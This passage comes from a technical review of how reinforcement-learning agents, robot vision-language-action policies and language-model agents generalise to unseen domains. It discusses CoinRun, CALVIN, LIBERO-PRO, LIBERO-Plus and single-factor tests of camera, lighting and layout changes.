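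The agent might have learned to run to the right or to head for the wall that always stood next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this with another controlled change, making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so its rule was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall".

A plain success rate can make this failure look like partial generalisation. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple policy that only moved right, with a random mixture of jumps, got it in 55.50%. Most of the coins that the trained agent collected had probably just been in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference came from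 the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

They also report 71.70% for an agent that used their proprietary method. That agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and produced two guesses about the true reward. A human picked the correct guess, and the agent then trained in such levels for another 100,000 steps, using that guess in place of the true reward. This isn't a zero-shot score, because the agent had already seen levels with moved coins.

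Varying the coin's position during training was a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that results improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a run in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Training on 100,000 levels without variation in this factor had not achieved this.

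How much variation an agent needs seems to depend on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner during training. Test results improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large.

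### Holding out a whole scene

Controllable environments let researchers set each factor directly, so if the score drops, the cause is clear. One of Ndir and colleagues' environments varies the length of a pendulum, and another varies the mass of a four-legged robot's torso.

Robotics benchmarks often hold out a whole scene instead. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) has four simulated scenes, A to D, in which a robot arm follows written instructions at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks. In the hardest version, a policy trains on recordings of people controlling the arm in A, B and C and is then tested in D. D has different textures, and its door, drawer, button and switch are in different positions. The desk, the robot and the fixed camera stay in the same place in all four scenes, and every element of D appeared somewhere in the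 training scenes.

CALVIN holds out new textures and new positions together, so if a policy fails in environment D, either change could be responsible. Success there is not evidence that the policy would work with the camera in a different place.

As a control, Mees and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on all four scenes, including D. The table gives this policy's success rate on 34 single tasks in D.

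| What the policy received | Trained in D only | Trained in A, B, C and D | Trained in A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 53.9% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| Fixed and gripper cameras | 51.8% | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| Fixed camera and touch sensor | 54.2% | 47.9% | 43.7% |
| Both cameras, with depth | 46.1% | 40.7% | 30.8% |

With the fixed camera alone, the success rate falls by 15 points between the first column and the last. The difficulty for this policy was learning from several scenes at once, since the policy trained in D along with the other scenes did even worse. With both cameras, adding A, B and C to the training lowered the success rate by only 2 points, and leaving out D lowered it by another 12. The comparison that isolates the effect of holding D out is with a policy trained on all the scenes, although that policy also had a third more data.

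The split is still in use, and scores are now far higher. Feng, Sun and Li (2026) report in *PAIR* that VLA-Adapter, a robot policy, completes the first of five consecutive tasks in D in 99.1% of attempts. It completes 4.42 of the five on average, and their addition to it raises this to 4.53. They also tested VLA-Adapter on another benchmark, LIBERO, where it succeeded 97.3% of the time. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera viewpoint, the lighting and five other properties and reports each separately, its overall success rate was 59.1%. The policy was trained separately for CALVIN and LIBERO, so these scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a policy can be nearly perfect in one held-out scene and still have serious weaknesses when factors that the scene doesn't vary are changed.

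### Which changes are harder?

Kirk and colleagues, building on work by Ke and others, give a rough order of difficulty. From easiest to hardest, it runs:

1. interpolation along a factor with a natural order, such as friction;
2. new combinations that involve a factor without one, such as a colour scheme;
3. extrapolation along an ordered factor;
4. extrapolation along an unordered factor, such as a type of object that never appeared in training.

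A test also becomes harder as more factors change at once. It becomes easier if training covered a wider range or more domains, but more practice in the same domains helps only up to a point.

They call this a partial ordering, which is apt because it ignores distance. Friction of 1.01 is extrapolation in the example above, but it is surely an easier test than (0.5, 0.5). Results also don't always follow the order. In CarRacing, LUSR lost more of its score in C1, which had a new combination, than in C2, which had a new background colour.

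Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, a proposal from October 2026, set out a similar scale for real robots. They list four held-out conditions "of increasing difficulty":

- an unseen object in a seen environment;
- an unseen environment for a seen task;
- an unseen task in a seen environment;
- an unseen combination of task and environment.

Felix and Yanase work for a company that is developing a robot for this purpose and have not yet reported results, so their order is a conjecture. The last condition is also ambiguous. If it means a familiar task in a familiar environment where the robot has never performed that task, Kirk and colleagues' order would make it easier than a completely new task. If both the task and the environment are new, it belongs at the end of the list. "Unseen environment" is also broad. A new kitchen differs from the old one in its lighting,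 surfaces and layout, and the result will not show which of these mattered.

Felix and Yanase plan to hold out each benchmark task from training in at least one evaluation, so that they can compare success on the same task when it is seen and when it is unseen. This addresses a problem with several of the experiments in the previous section, where the unseen domains may have been easier or harder than the seen ones.

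### Is it fair to test extrapolation?

Kirk and colleagues themselves doubt that standard methods can pass the harder tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for what it does in the training domains, and they see no reason to expect it to behave correctly at values entirely absent from those domains. They give the example of an agent trained from scratch on a single level of the dungeon game NetHack. A very different level may contain things the agent has never encountered, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to know what to do.

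The objection is strongest when training does not determine the right answer. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the researchers cared about shape or colour, and the agents could not have learned which from their training. A method that happened to favour shape would have scored better without learning anything more about the task.

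Extrapolation can depend on more than luck. The CoinRun agent trained with coins in the last fifth of the level also handled coins far outside that range. Because the coin's position had varied slightly in training, running to the end worked less well than going to the coin. An extrapolation test is much fairer to the training method when the factor varied at least somewhat in training than when it never varied.

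The objection is also about what to expect from a method, not whether the test is worth running. Someone who plans to use a robot on hillsides needs to know if it can handle a slope, even if its training gives no reason to expect that it can. Kirk and colleagues don't rule out this kind of generalisation, but they think it will take something beyond standard reinforcement learning, such as transfer from related environments, built-in assumptions about what can vary, or adaptation during the test. Failing an extrapolation test is therefore a good reason not to deploy the agent in such domains, but a poor reason to reject the algorithm that trained it unless another algorithm passed with the same training data.

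## Why does a high score in seen domains not establish robustness?

The CoinRun agents' training scores could not show whether the agents had learned to fetch the coin or to run to the end of the level. The same problem can arise with any agent.

Suppose one robot arm finds a mug by recognising it, and another reaches for the spot where the mug has always stood. In every seen domain the mug is on that spot, so the two arms make the same movements. The same movements in the same environment earn the same return:

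$$G(\pi_1, c) = G(\pi_2, c) \quad \text{for every seen context } c$$

Any statistic a researcher calculates from these returns, such as the average or the worst case, will also be the same for both policies. Running more episodes or adding more domains with the mug in its usual spot won't help. Only a domain with the mug somewhere else can tell the policies apart.

A high score in seen domains is compatible with the agent having learned either the right cue or the wrong one. Not every unseen domain can distinguish the two. If the researcher paints the mug blue but leaves it where it was, an arm that has learned to reach for that spot rather than for the mug will still pass.

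Two policies can score about the same in the domain they were trained in and very differently in an unseen one. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained language-model agents, which read a description of their situation and write their next action as text. One agent reasoned step by step before acting and another did not. After training in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the reasoning agent succeeded there 73% of the time and the other agent 77%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the reasoning agent succeeded 15.2% of the time and the other agent 0.8%. Anyone who chose the agent with the higher ALFWorld score would have picked the one that almost always failed in WebShop.

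### What a small source error leaves open

Ben-David and colleagues gave the classical formal treatment in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It covers classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. If $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate of a classifier $h$ in the source domain and $\epsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in the target domain, then

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda$$

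The second term measures how far apart the domains are, from the point of view of the class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers under consideration:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P_S[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - P_T[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \right|$$

The second term measures the largest change between the domains in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. The third term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

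The second term quantifies the argument about the two arms. If two classifiers never disagree in the source domain but disagree on 60% of inputs in the target domain, the term is at least 0.6. With a term of exactly 0.6, a source error of 2% and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, the upper bound on target error is 63%. Reducing the source error to zero would lower the bound only to 61%.

The third term, $\lambda$, can be large even when the domains look identical. An empty country lane may look the same in England and France, but a car must keep left in England and right in France. A rule that is always right in England is therefore always wrong in France, so $\lambda$ is 1.

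The bound also helps explain what exposure in the representation stage can achieve. A researcher can estimate the second term from unlabelled images of both domains, and an encoder can reduce it by giving corresponding images the same code, as LUSR tries to do. But $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers in the target domain, which unlabelled images don't contain. An encoder that discards all signs of rain can even increase $\lambda$, because no policy that relies on its codes can brake earlier on wet roads. For an unseen domain, the researcher has no data to estimate either term.

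The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be far lower. Unlike a classifier's predictions, a policy's actions also affect what it observes next, so one early mistake can take it into situations it never met in training. The bound is more useful for showing what a source score leaves out than for predicting how an agent will do.

### LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many models score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals. Only the objects' starting states differ, and the differences are almost invisible. The test therefore consists of new episodes in seen domains, and a policy could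 do well by repeating the movements it practised.

To find out whether models do this, Zhou and colleagues made five kinds of change to LIBERO's 40 tasks, which come in four suites of ten:

- **Appearance:** an object has a different colour, texture or size.
- **Position:** objects start in different places.
- **Wording:** the instruction is a paraphrase of the original.
- **Task:** the instruction names a different object or action, and the condition for success changes with it.
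- **Environment:** the task takes place in another of LIBERO's settings.

The LIBERO PRO project tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. Its site, *LIBERO PRO Webpage*, lists the results for each suite. The table gives the average of the four suites as a percentage.

| Model | Unchanged | Appearance | Position | Wording | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97 | 93 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 68 |
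| π0 | 92 | 91 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 39 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 96 | 21 | 96 | 1 | 53 |

The paper's abstract describes a collapse to 0.0%, which is true of OpenVLA and π0 when positions or tasks change, but not of the other changes. π0.5 also did better than the others with new positions, but unevenly. It succeeded at least 88% of the time on each of seven tasks and at most 2% of the time on each of 28 others.

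The high scores for appearance and wording are hard to interpret, because a policy that repeats a memorised movement would pass both tests. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined one task more closely, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the salad dressing with a similar-looking one that was not in the training set, the robot still succeeded. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. It also put the salad dressing in the basket when the instruction was just "xxx". When they removed the target object, the movement stayed nearly the same.

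These demonstrations are good evidence of which cues the model uses, at least in this task. They are weaker evidence that it performs poorly, because "xxx" has no correct response and nothing suggests the model was trained to stop when an instruction made no sense.

The models can't be ignoring instructions completely, though. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy that never used the instruction could not score 97%. It must at least use the instruction as a label that selects the right movement. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, draw the same conclusion from earlier benchmark studies, which found that most such models treat instructions as task identifiers. They attribute this to the training data, where each recording contains many images and actions but only one instruction, so a model can learn to predict most actions from the images alone.

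A model may still fail on an unfamiliar request in a domain labelled as seen. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

### Were the changed tasks fair?

A score of zero means little if no policy could have succeeded. Zhou and colleagues limited the changes to physically possible arrangements and built the changed tasks only from objects and actions in the training set, so these tasks are new combinations as defined in the previous section.

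The position test is harsher than the paper suggests when it describes the changes as small. *RageVLA* (2026) explains that the released version swaps the starting regions of two objects, and that the size of the change can't be adjusted. But smaller changes also caused failures. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects by gradually larger distances, success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond 0.4 for π0.5.

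A fault in the benchmark's released code raises a more serious doubt. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the code took each instruction from a file name that still contained the original wording. In the task test, the policy was given the original instruction but scored on the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction correctly would have failed. In the wording test, the policy never received the paraphrase. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. If the published scores came from this code, the wording and task columns are not valid evidence. The position and appearance columns are unaffected because those tests keep the original instruction.

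*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* corrected the fault and repeated the task test. In the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded 11.0% of the time, compared with the 1% that Zhou and colleagues had reported. A simple scripted program given the same instructions and the objects' exact positions succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts. The changed tasks are therefore feasible, and a low score on them is a real, though not total, failure.

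Newer models still often fail under these changes. Xu and colleagues' best policy averaged 27% over the position and task tests, and reached 62% on both in the Spatial suite. They note that repeating a training movement fails under either change, so the policy must have succeeded some other way. PatchWAM, the model presented in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), scored 98.4% on the unchanged tasks, but 8.8% with new positions and 5.0% on changed tasks.

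### Language-model agents in other environments

In LIBERO-PRO, the robot and its basic skills stay the same. Two studies from 2026 tested a larger change. Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning in one environment had to act in others with different goals, observations and commands.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model in one text-based environment and tested it in five: WebShop; ALFWorld; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; and BabyAI, where it carries out instructions in a grid world. The table gives average scores over eight attempts per task, with the training environment in bold. The last column gives the average change in the four other environments.

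| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 15.30 | 23.66 | 14.50 | 13.19 | 61.83 | |
| 3B, WebShop | **87.86** | 25.84 | 18.50 | 23.06 | 70.91 | +6.29 |
| 3B, SearchQA | 22.97 | **41.78** | 22.75 | 12.13 | 65.72 | +4.69 |
| 3B, TextCraft | 14.46 | 22.16 | **73.88** | 11.00 | 63.73 | −0.66 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 21.86 | 23.50 | 24.88 | **91.81** | 64.68 | +4.91 |
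| 3B, BabyAI | 28.36 | 22.63 | 16.75 | 4.50 | **86.55** | +1.40 |
| 7B, before training | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | |
| 7B, WebShop | **86.50** | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
| 7B, SearchQA | 47.07 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| 7B, TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | **92.00** | 72.91 | +3.13 |
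| 7B, BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | **88.79** | −3.23 |

Training raised the score in the training environment by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 points for the 7B model. In the other environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. Most of the held-out scores rose, but 12 of the 40 fell.

The worst fall was in WebShop, where the 7B model trained in BabyAI dropped from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list, so it failed to produce valid actions in environments without one. Throughout BabyAI, picking an action from the list and working out what can be done lead to the same behaviour. Their explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because the 3B model had the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

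Liu and colleagues' results were less encouraging. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The base model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two starting versions. Version 1 had brief reinforcement learning in WebShop. Version 2 had supervised training on recorded attempts from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The table gives percentage success rates averaged over three runs. It omits SciWorld results for agents trained from version 1 because they still almost never succeeded there.

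| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Version 1 | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Version 1 | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| Version 1 | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| Version 2 | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Version 2 | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
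| Version 2 | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Version 2 | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| Version 2 | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every agent improved by at least 20 points in its training environment, but 16 of the 18 scores elsewhere fell. Some of those other environments weren't new to the agents, though Liu and colleagues call them unseen. Both starting versions had already trained in WebShop, and version 2 had also trained on attempts from ALFWorld and SciWorld, so much of the decline could be forgetting. Neither version had trained in Sokoban, where scores rose slightly for agents that started from version 1 and fell by 2 to 5 points for those that started from version 2. Version 1 hadn't trained in ALFWorld either, and its scores there fell by 5 points after training in Sokoban and by 15 after training in WebShop.

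Forgetting may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Xi and colleagues' models had no such preparation to lose. But it doesn't explain the falls in ALFWorld from version 1. The studies also used different models and training settings, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Across the two studies, gains of 20 to 80 points in the training environment came with a gain, no change or a substantial loss elsewhere.

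### Do seen and unseen scores rise together?

Even if two policies could score the same in seen domains and generalise differently, one could argue that this seldom happens in practice. The best-known evidence comes from image classification. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of classifiers on familiar test data and on data from a shifted source, such as newly collected photographs. On many shifts, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other on a suitable scale, so a classifier that did better on familiar images almost always did better on the new ones too.

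The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from other hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues found real datasets on which it was negative, and argued that earlier researchers had missed such cases because of the models they chose. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that many popular benchmarks don't include shifts that would make misleading cues fail. On such benchmarks, one would expect a strong linear correlation whichever cues the models use.

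Even a perfect correlation between scores in seen and unseen domains would not establish robustness. If every model loses 30 points in a new domain, seen scores will rank the models correctly but overstate how well each will do there. The correlation helps with choosing a model, but whether to deploy it depends on its actual score in the new domain.

For agents, the correlation between scores in seen and unseen domains looks unreliable. Liu and colleagues doubled the length of training in Sokoban, starting from version 2. The gain in Sokoban rose from 35.7 to 68.4 points, but success fell from 20.0% to 17.5% in ALFWorld and from 13.0% to 9.7% in SciWorld, and rose from 34.0% to 36.9% in WebShop. In another experiment, they added irrelevant text to the agent's observations while it trained in WebShop. Its WebShop score was 66.0% with the added text and 67.0% without it, but its success in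 ALFWorld was 25.8% with the text and 17.0% without it.

Robot policies now score so high on standard LIBERO that the scores can hardly separate them. VLA-Adapter scored 97.3% there and 59.1% on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% and 80.03% for another policy, ABot-M0. Neither policy had extra training for LIBERO-Plus, yet ABot-M0 did about 21 points better after the changes despite its slightly lower seen score. These are only two policies, and a wider range would probably show some correlation between seen and unseen scores, because an arm that can't lift a bowl in a familiar scene is unlikely to manage it in a new one.

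### When a seen score is informative

A low score in seen domains usually predicts a low score in a new one, unless the new domain is easier. A high score is stronger evidence of robustness when the cues an agent is likely to use already call for different actions in the seen domains, as in CoinRun levels where the coin's position varies.

How well a score carries over also depends on how much the new domain differs from the old ones. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks, and its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The website and its commands were the same, so what the agent had learned about them remained useful. A high score on the easy tasks was therefore a reasonable guide to the hard ones, although it would have been a poor guide to ALFWorld.

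Readers also need seen scores to interpret unseen ones. PatchWAM succeeded 98.4% of the time when nothing had changed but only 8.8% of the time with new positions, which suggests a problem with positions. If it had scored 10% on the unchanged tasks, the more likely explanation would be that it had never learned the tasks.

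## Which held-out factors cause agents to fail?

PatchWAM's low score with new positions was informative because the instruction, the objects and the robot stayed the same. In a single-factor test, the researcher likewise keeps the task fixed, changes one factor, such as the camera angle, and attributes any drop in the score to that change. Repeating the test for each factor lets the researcher rank the changes by how much they lower the agent's score.

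Studies only partly agree on how to rank the factors that cause agents to fail. Robot policies often fail when the camera moves or the arm starts in a different pose. New backgrounds and lighting barely affect some agents but cause others to fail.

### What a single-factor test needs

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, show why the attribution works when a change is purely visual. Suppose an agent chooses each action from the current image alone. Let $O_c(o|s)$ be the probability that the environment draws image $o$ when the underlying state is $s$ and the context is $c$, and let $\pi(a|o)$ be the probability that the agent responds to that image with action $a$. Averaging over the images gives the agent's effective behaviour in each state:

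$$\pi_c(a|s) = \sum_o \pi(a|o)\, O_c(o|s)$$

For example, an agent in a platform game might jump at the edge of a pit 95% of the time when the background is black, but only 20% of the time when it is purple, even though its network is the same. If the rules of movement and the rewards are also the same, an agent that played this way against the black background would earn the same return as it does against the purple one, so the whole gap in return comes from how the agent reacts to the new images.

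A test that changes the images an agent sees is fair only if an agent could still solve the task from what it observes. If the new context turned every image black, the drop in performance would still come from the images, but no agent could do better. One way to check is to train an agent under the changed condition and see whether it succeeds.

The best behaviour should also stay the same, as it does when a wall is repainted. Moving an object changes it, because the arm has to take a different path. In one of LIBERO-PRO's position tests, Xu and colleagues found that their policy usually went for the right object but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles. A low score in such a test can therefore result from poor steering as well as from failure to find the object.

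Even a fair test that varies one factor at a time misses interactions between factors. An agent may handle dim light alone and a tilted camera alone, but fail when the two are combined.

### Cameras, textures and starting poses

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of this kind. It used a real robot and a simulated benchmark called Factor World. The real robot learned by imitating over 115,000 human demonstrations and was tested on picking up a named object, such as a drinks can, from the top of a cabinet.

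| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractor objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

The robot made 12 attempts with each new version of a factor, and each factor had two or three versions, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little. The two large drops are clear. Patterned paper on the wall behind the workspace hardly affected the robot, but it did nearly 40 points worse when Xie and colleagues covered the work surface with the same paper.

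The robot's head stayed at one angle in every training demonstration, so the camera angle never varied, while backgrounds varied considerably. The table therefore compares a factor that was constant in training with one that varied and was then tested at new values, which probably explains some of the difference between cameras and backgrounds.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten vision-language-action models on a much larger set of changes to LIBERO's 40 tasks. Their benchmark has 10,030 tasks and seven factors:

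- **Camera:** the distance, position or angle of the fixed camera.
- **Starting pose:** the initial angles of the robot's joints.
- **Wording:** longer or less direct instructions.
- **Lighting:** the colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
- **Background:** the textures of the scene and the work surface.
- **Image noise:** blur, fog and similar distortions.
- **Layout:** extra objects, or a new position for the target object.

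The table gives success rates as percentages. The first four rows are zero-shot for these changes, since none of the ten models had trained on the changed tasks. The last two rows show one model before and after training on those tasks.

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten | 26.1 | 26.6 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 49.1 | 58.5 |
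| Best of the ten in each column | 65.1 | 46.2 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 10.4 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 69.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| The same model after training on changed tasks | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 77.6 |

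A moved camera and a new starting pose were the hardest changes on average, and no model reached 50% with new starting poses. Changes to lighting and background were much easier, as they were for Xie and colleagues' robot.

Scores in the camera column depend on which cameras the robot has. The test moves only the fixed camera, so a model with a second camera on the robot's wrist still receives one familiar view. OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% with the wrist camera and 10.4% without it. The wrist camera also helps when the lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When they blacked out both images, success rates fell almost to zero.

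OpenVLA-OFT did about as well in LIBERO's Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one, so its high wording score is weak evidence that it understands language. The layout score combines adding extra objects with moving the target object. Several models lost little from the first change but a lot from the second, and a single score doesn't show that difference.

Only some of the changes fit Fei and colleagues' description of them as modest. The camera can move 15° to 75° around the scene or to twice its original distance.

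Fei and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, based on how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved them. All four solved the level-1 tasks, and none solved the level-5 tasks. The levels therefore measure how difficult the tasks were for these models, not how much the scene had changed. The four models' scores fall from level to level largely by construction, and a model with different weaknesses might solve some level-5 tasks easily. Fei and colleagues had also removed tasks that all or most of their models solved, but this seems to have had a small effect. OpenVLA-OFT's camera score was 59.7% before the selection and 56.4% after it.

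### Progress without success

Cherepanov and colleagues' benchmark uses a simple platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to the right. It contains 34 pairs of training and test versions. The two versions in each pair differ in one visual setting but have the same rules and rewards. The researchers trained agents from scratch with PPO, the learning algorithm also used in Procgen, and ran each pair ten times. An attempt succeeds if the agent travels 490 units, and the best runs cover about 500.

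| What changed | Pairs | Success in training version | Success in test version | Success lost | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Image filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |

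The losses are relative to the training version. The figures are optimistic because Cherepanov and colleagues recorded each run's best value at any point in training.

The changes rank differently in the last two columns. New backgrounds reduced the distance travelled the most, but filters such as altered brightness or hue reduced the success rate the most. With a new layout colour, the average distance fell only from 452 to 434 units, while the success rate fell from 86% to 32%. An agent that stops just before the finish covers nearly the full distance but still fails. Because the reward is mainly for forward progress, the return can also be fairly high when the agent hardly ever finishes.

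Measuring only distance would therefore have missed most of the damage from filters. Measuring only success exaggerates the damage if many agents stop just short, and a policy with very little skill can score well. A fixed policy that always pressed "right" and "jump" succeeded 59% of the time, more often than the trained agents did in five of the six groups of test versions. It ignores the image, so no visual change can affect it. Its return was about −5,000, far worse than that of any trained agent, because every jump carries a penalty. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend reading success, progress and return together.

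The averages also hide large differences within a group. In the distractor group, adding characters of 27 different kinds did not affect success, but adding seven shapes identical to the agent reduced it by 92%. The agent sees one frame at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, so it may have had trouble telling which shape it was controlling. Training an agent among such look-alikes would test whether the task can still be solved from a single frame.

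### How much does varied training help?

Cherepanov and colleagues tested two sets of agents in the platform game on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, which neither set had seen in training. Agents trained on black backgrounds lost 98.9% of their success, while those trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%. Training with photographs as backgrounds reduced the loss further. Agents trained with one photograph lost 9.6% of their success with another, and agents trained with three lost none.

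Xie and colleagues studied variety more systematically in Factor World, a benchmark with 19 simulated robot tasks and 11 factors. They used three of the tasks and seven of the factors. They gave each training environment its own combination of lighting, textures, distractors, and camera and table positions, then trained policies on 5, 20, 50 or 100 such environments. To test a factor, they drew 100 new values for it and measured how far the success rate fell below the rate in the training environments.

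The largest gap for any factor fell from 0.4 (40 percentage points) with five training environments to less than 0.1 with 100. The number of demonstrations per task stayed the same (2,000 for one task and 1,000 for each of the others), so the policies had more variety but no more data. Success in the training environments fell slightly as their number rose, which would account for a small part of the narrowing.

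All seven factors varied between the training environments, and the camera positions in the test came from the same range as those in training. The result therefore doesn't cover a factor that stays constant in training.

The last row of Fei and colleagues' table suggests that scores improve much less on a factor that the extra training data didn't vary. That data had more than 20,000 demonstrations with new cameras, lighting, textures, wording, noise and distractor objects, but no new starting poses. The camera score rose by 37 points and the starting-pose score by only 9. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5°, so the camera score of 92.8% is close to a score in familiar conditions. The layout score also mixes seen and unseen changes, because the extra data included distractors but no moved targets.

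This training raised the model's overall success rate from 67.9% to 79.5%. ABot-M0, the 2026 policy from the previous section, reached a similar 80.03% with no extra training for these changes. These overall scores don't show whether moved cameras and new starting poses are still the policies' main weaknesses.

Xie and colleagues found that variety from other tasks can help too. Only 35.2% of the real robot's demonstrations came from the test setting. The rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge or working a cereal dispenser. When trained without these, the robot did about as well on the original tasks but much worse after most of the changes. They also trained it on a mixed set the same size as the set from the test setting, so it saw far fewer examples of picking up objects. It coped about equally well with most changes, but with new distractors it succeeded 44.4% of the time instead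 of 75.0%.

### How large is the change?

A factor can be harmless at one setting and cause severe failures at another. The benchmark *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) measured this for robot policies trained on LIBERO.

The first test ran 12 policies on 270 scenarios without any added disturbance. Some tasks were of a familiar type, with the same layout rules and forms of instruction as LIBERO's training data. Others introduced changes such as new categories of object or new combinations of steps. The policies averaged 32.9% on the familiar type and 7.2% on the unfamiliar type. Even the familiar tasks were new instances, so neither figure measures performance on the training tasks.

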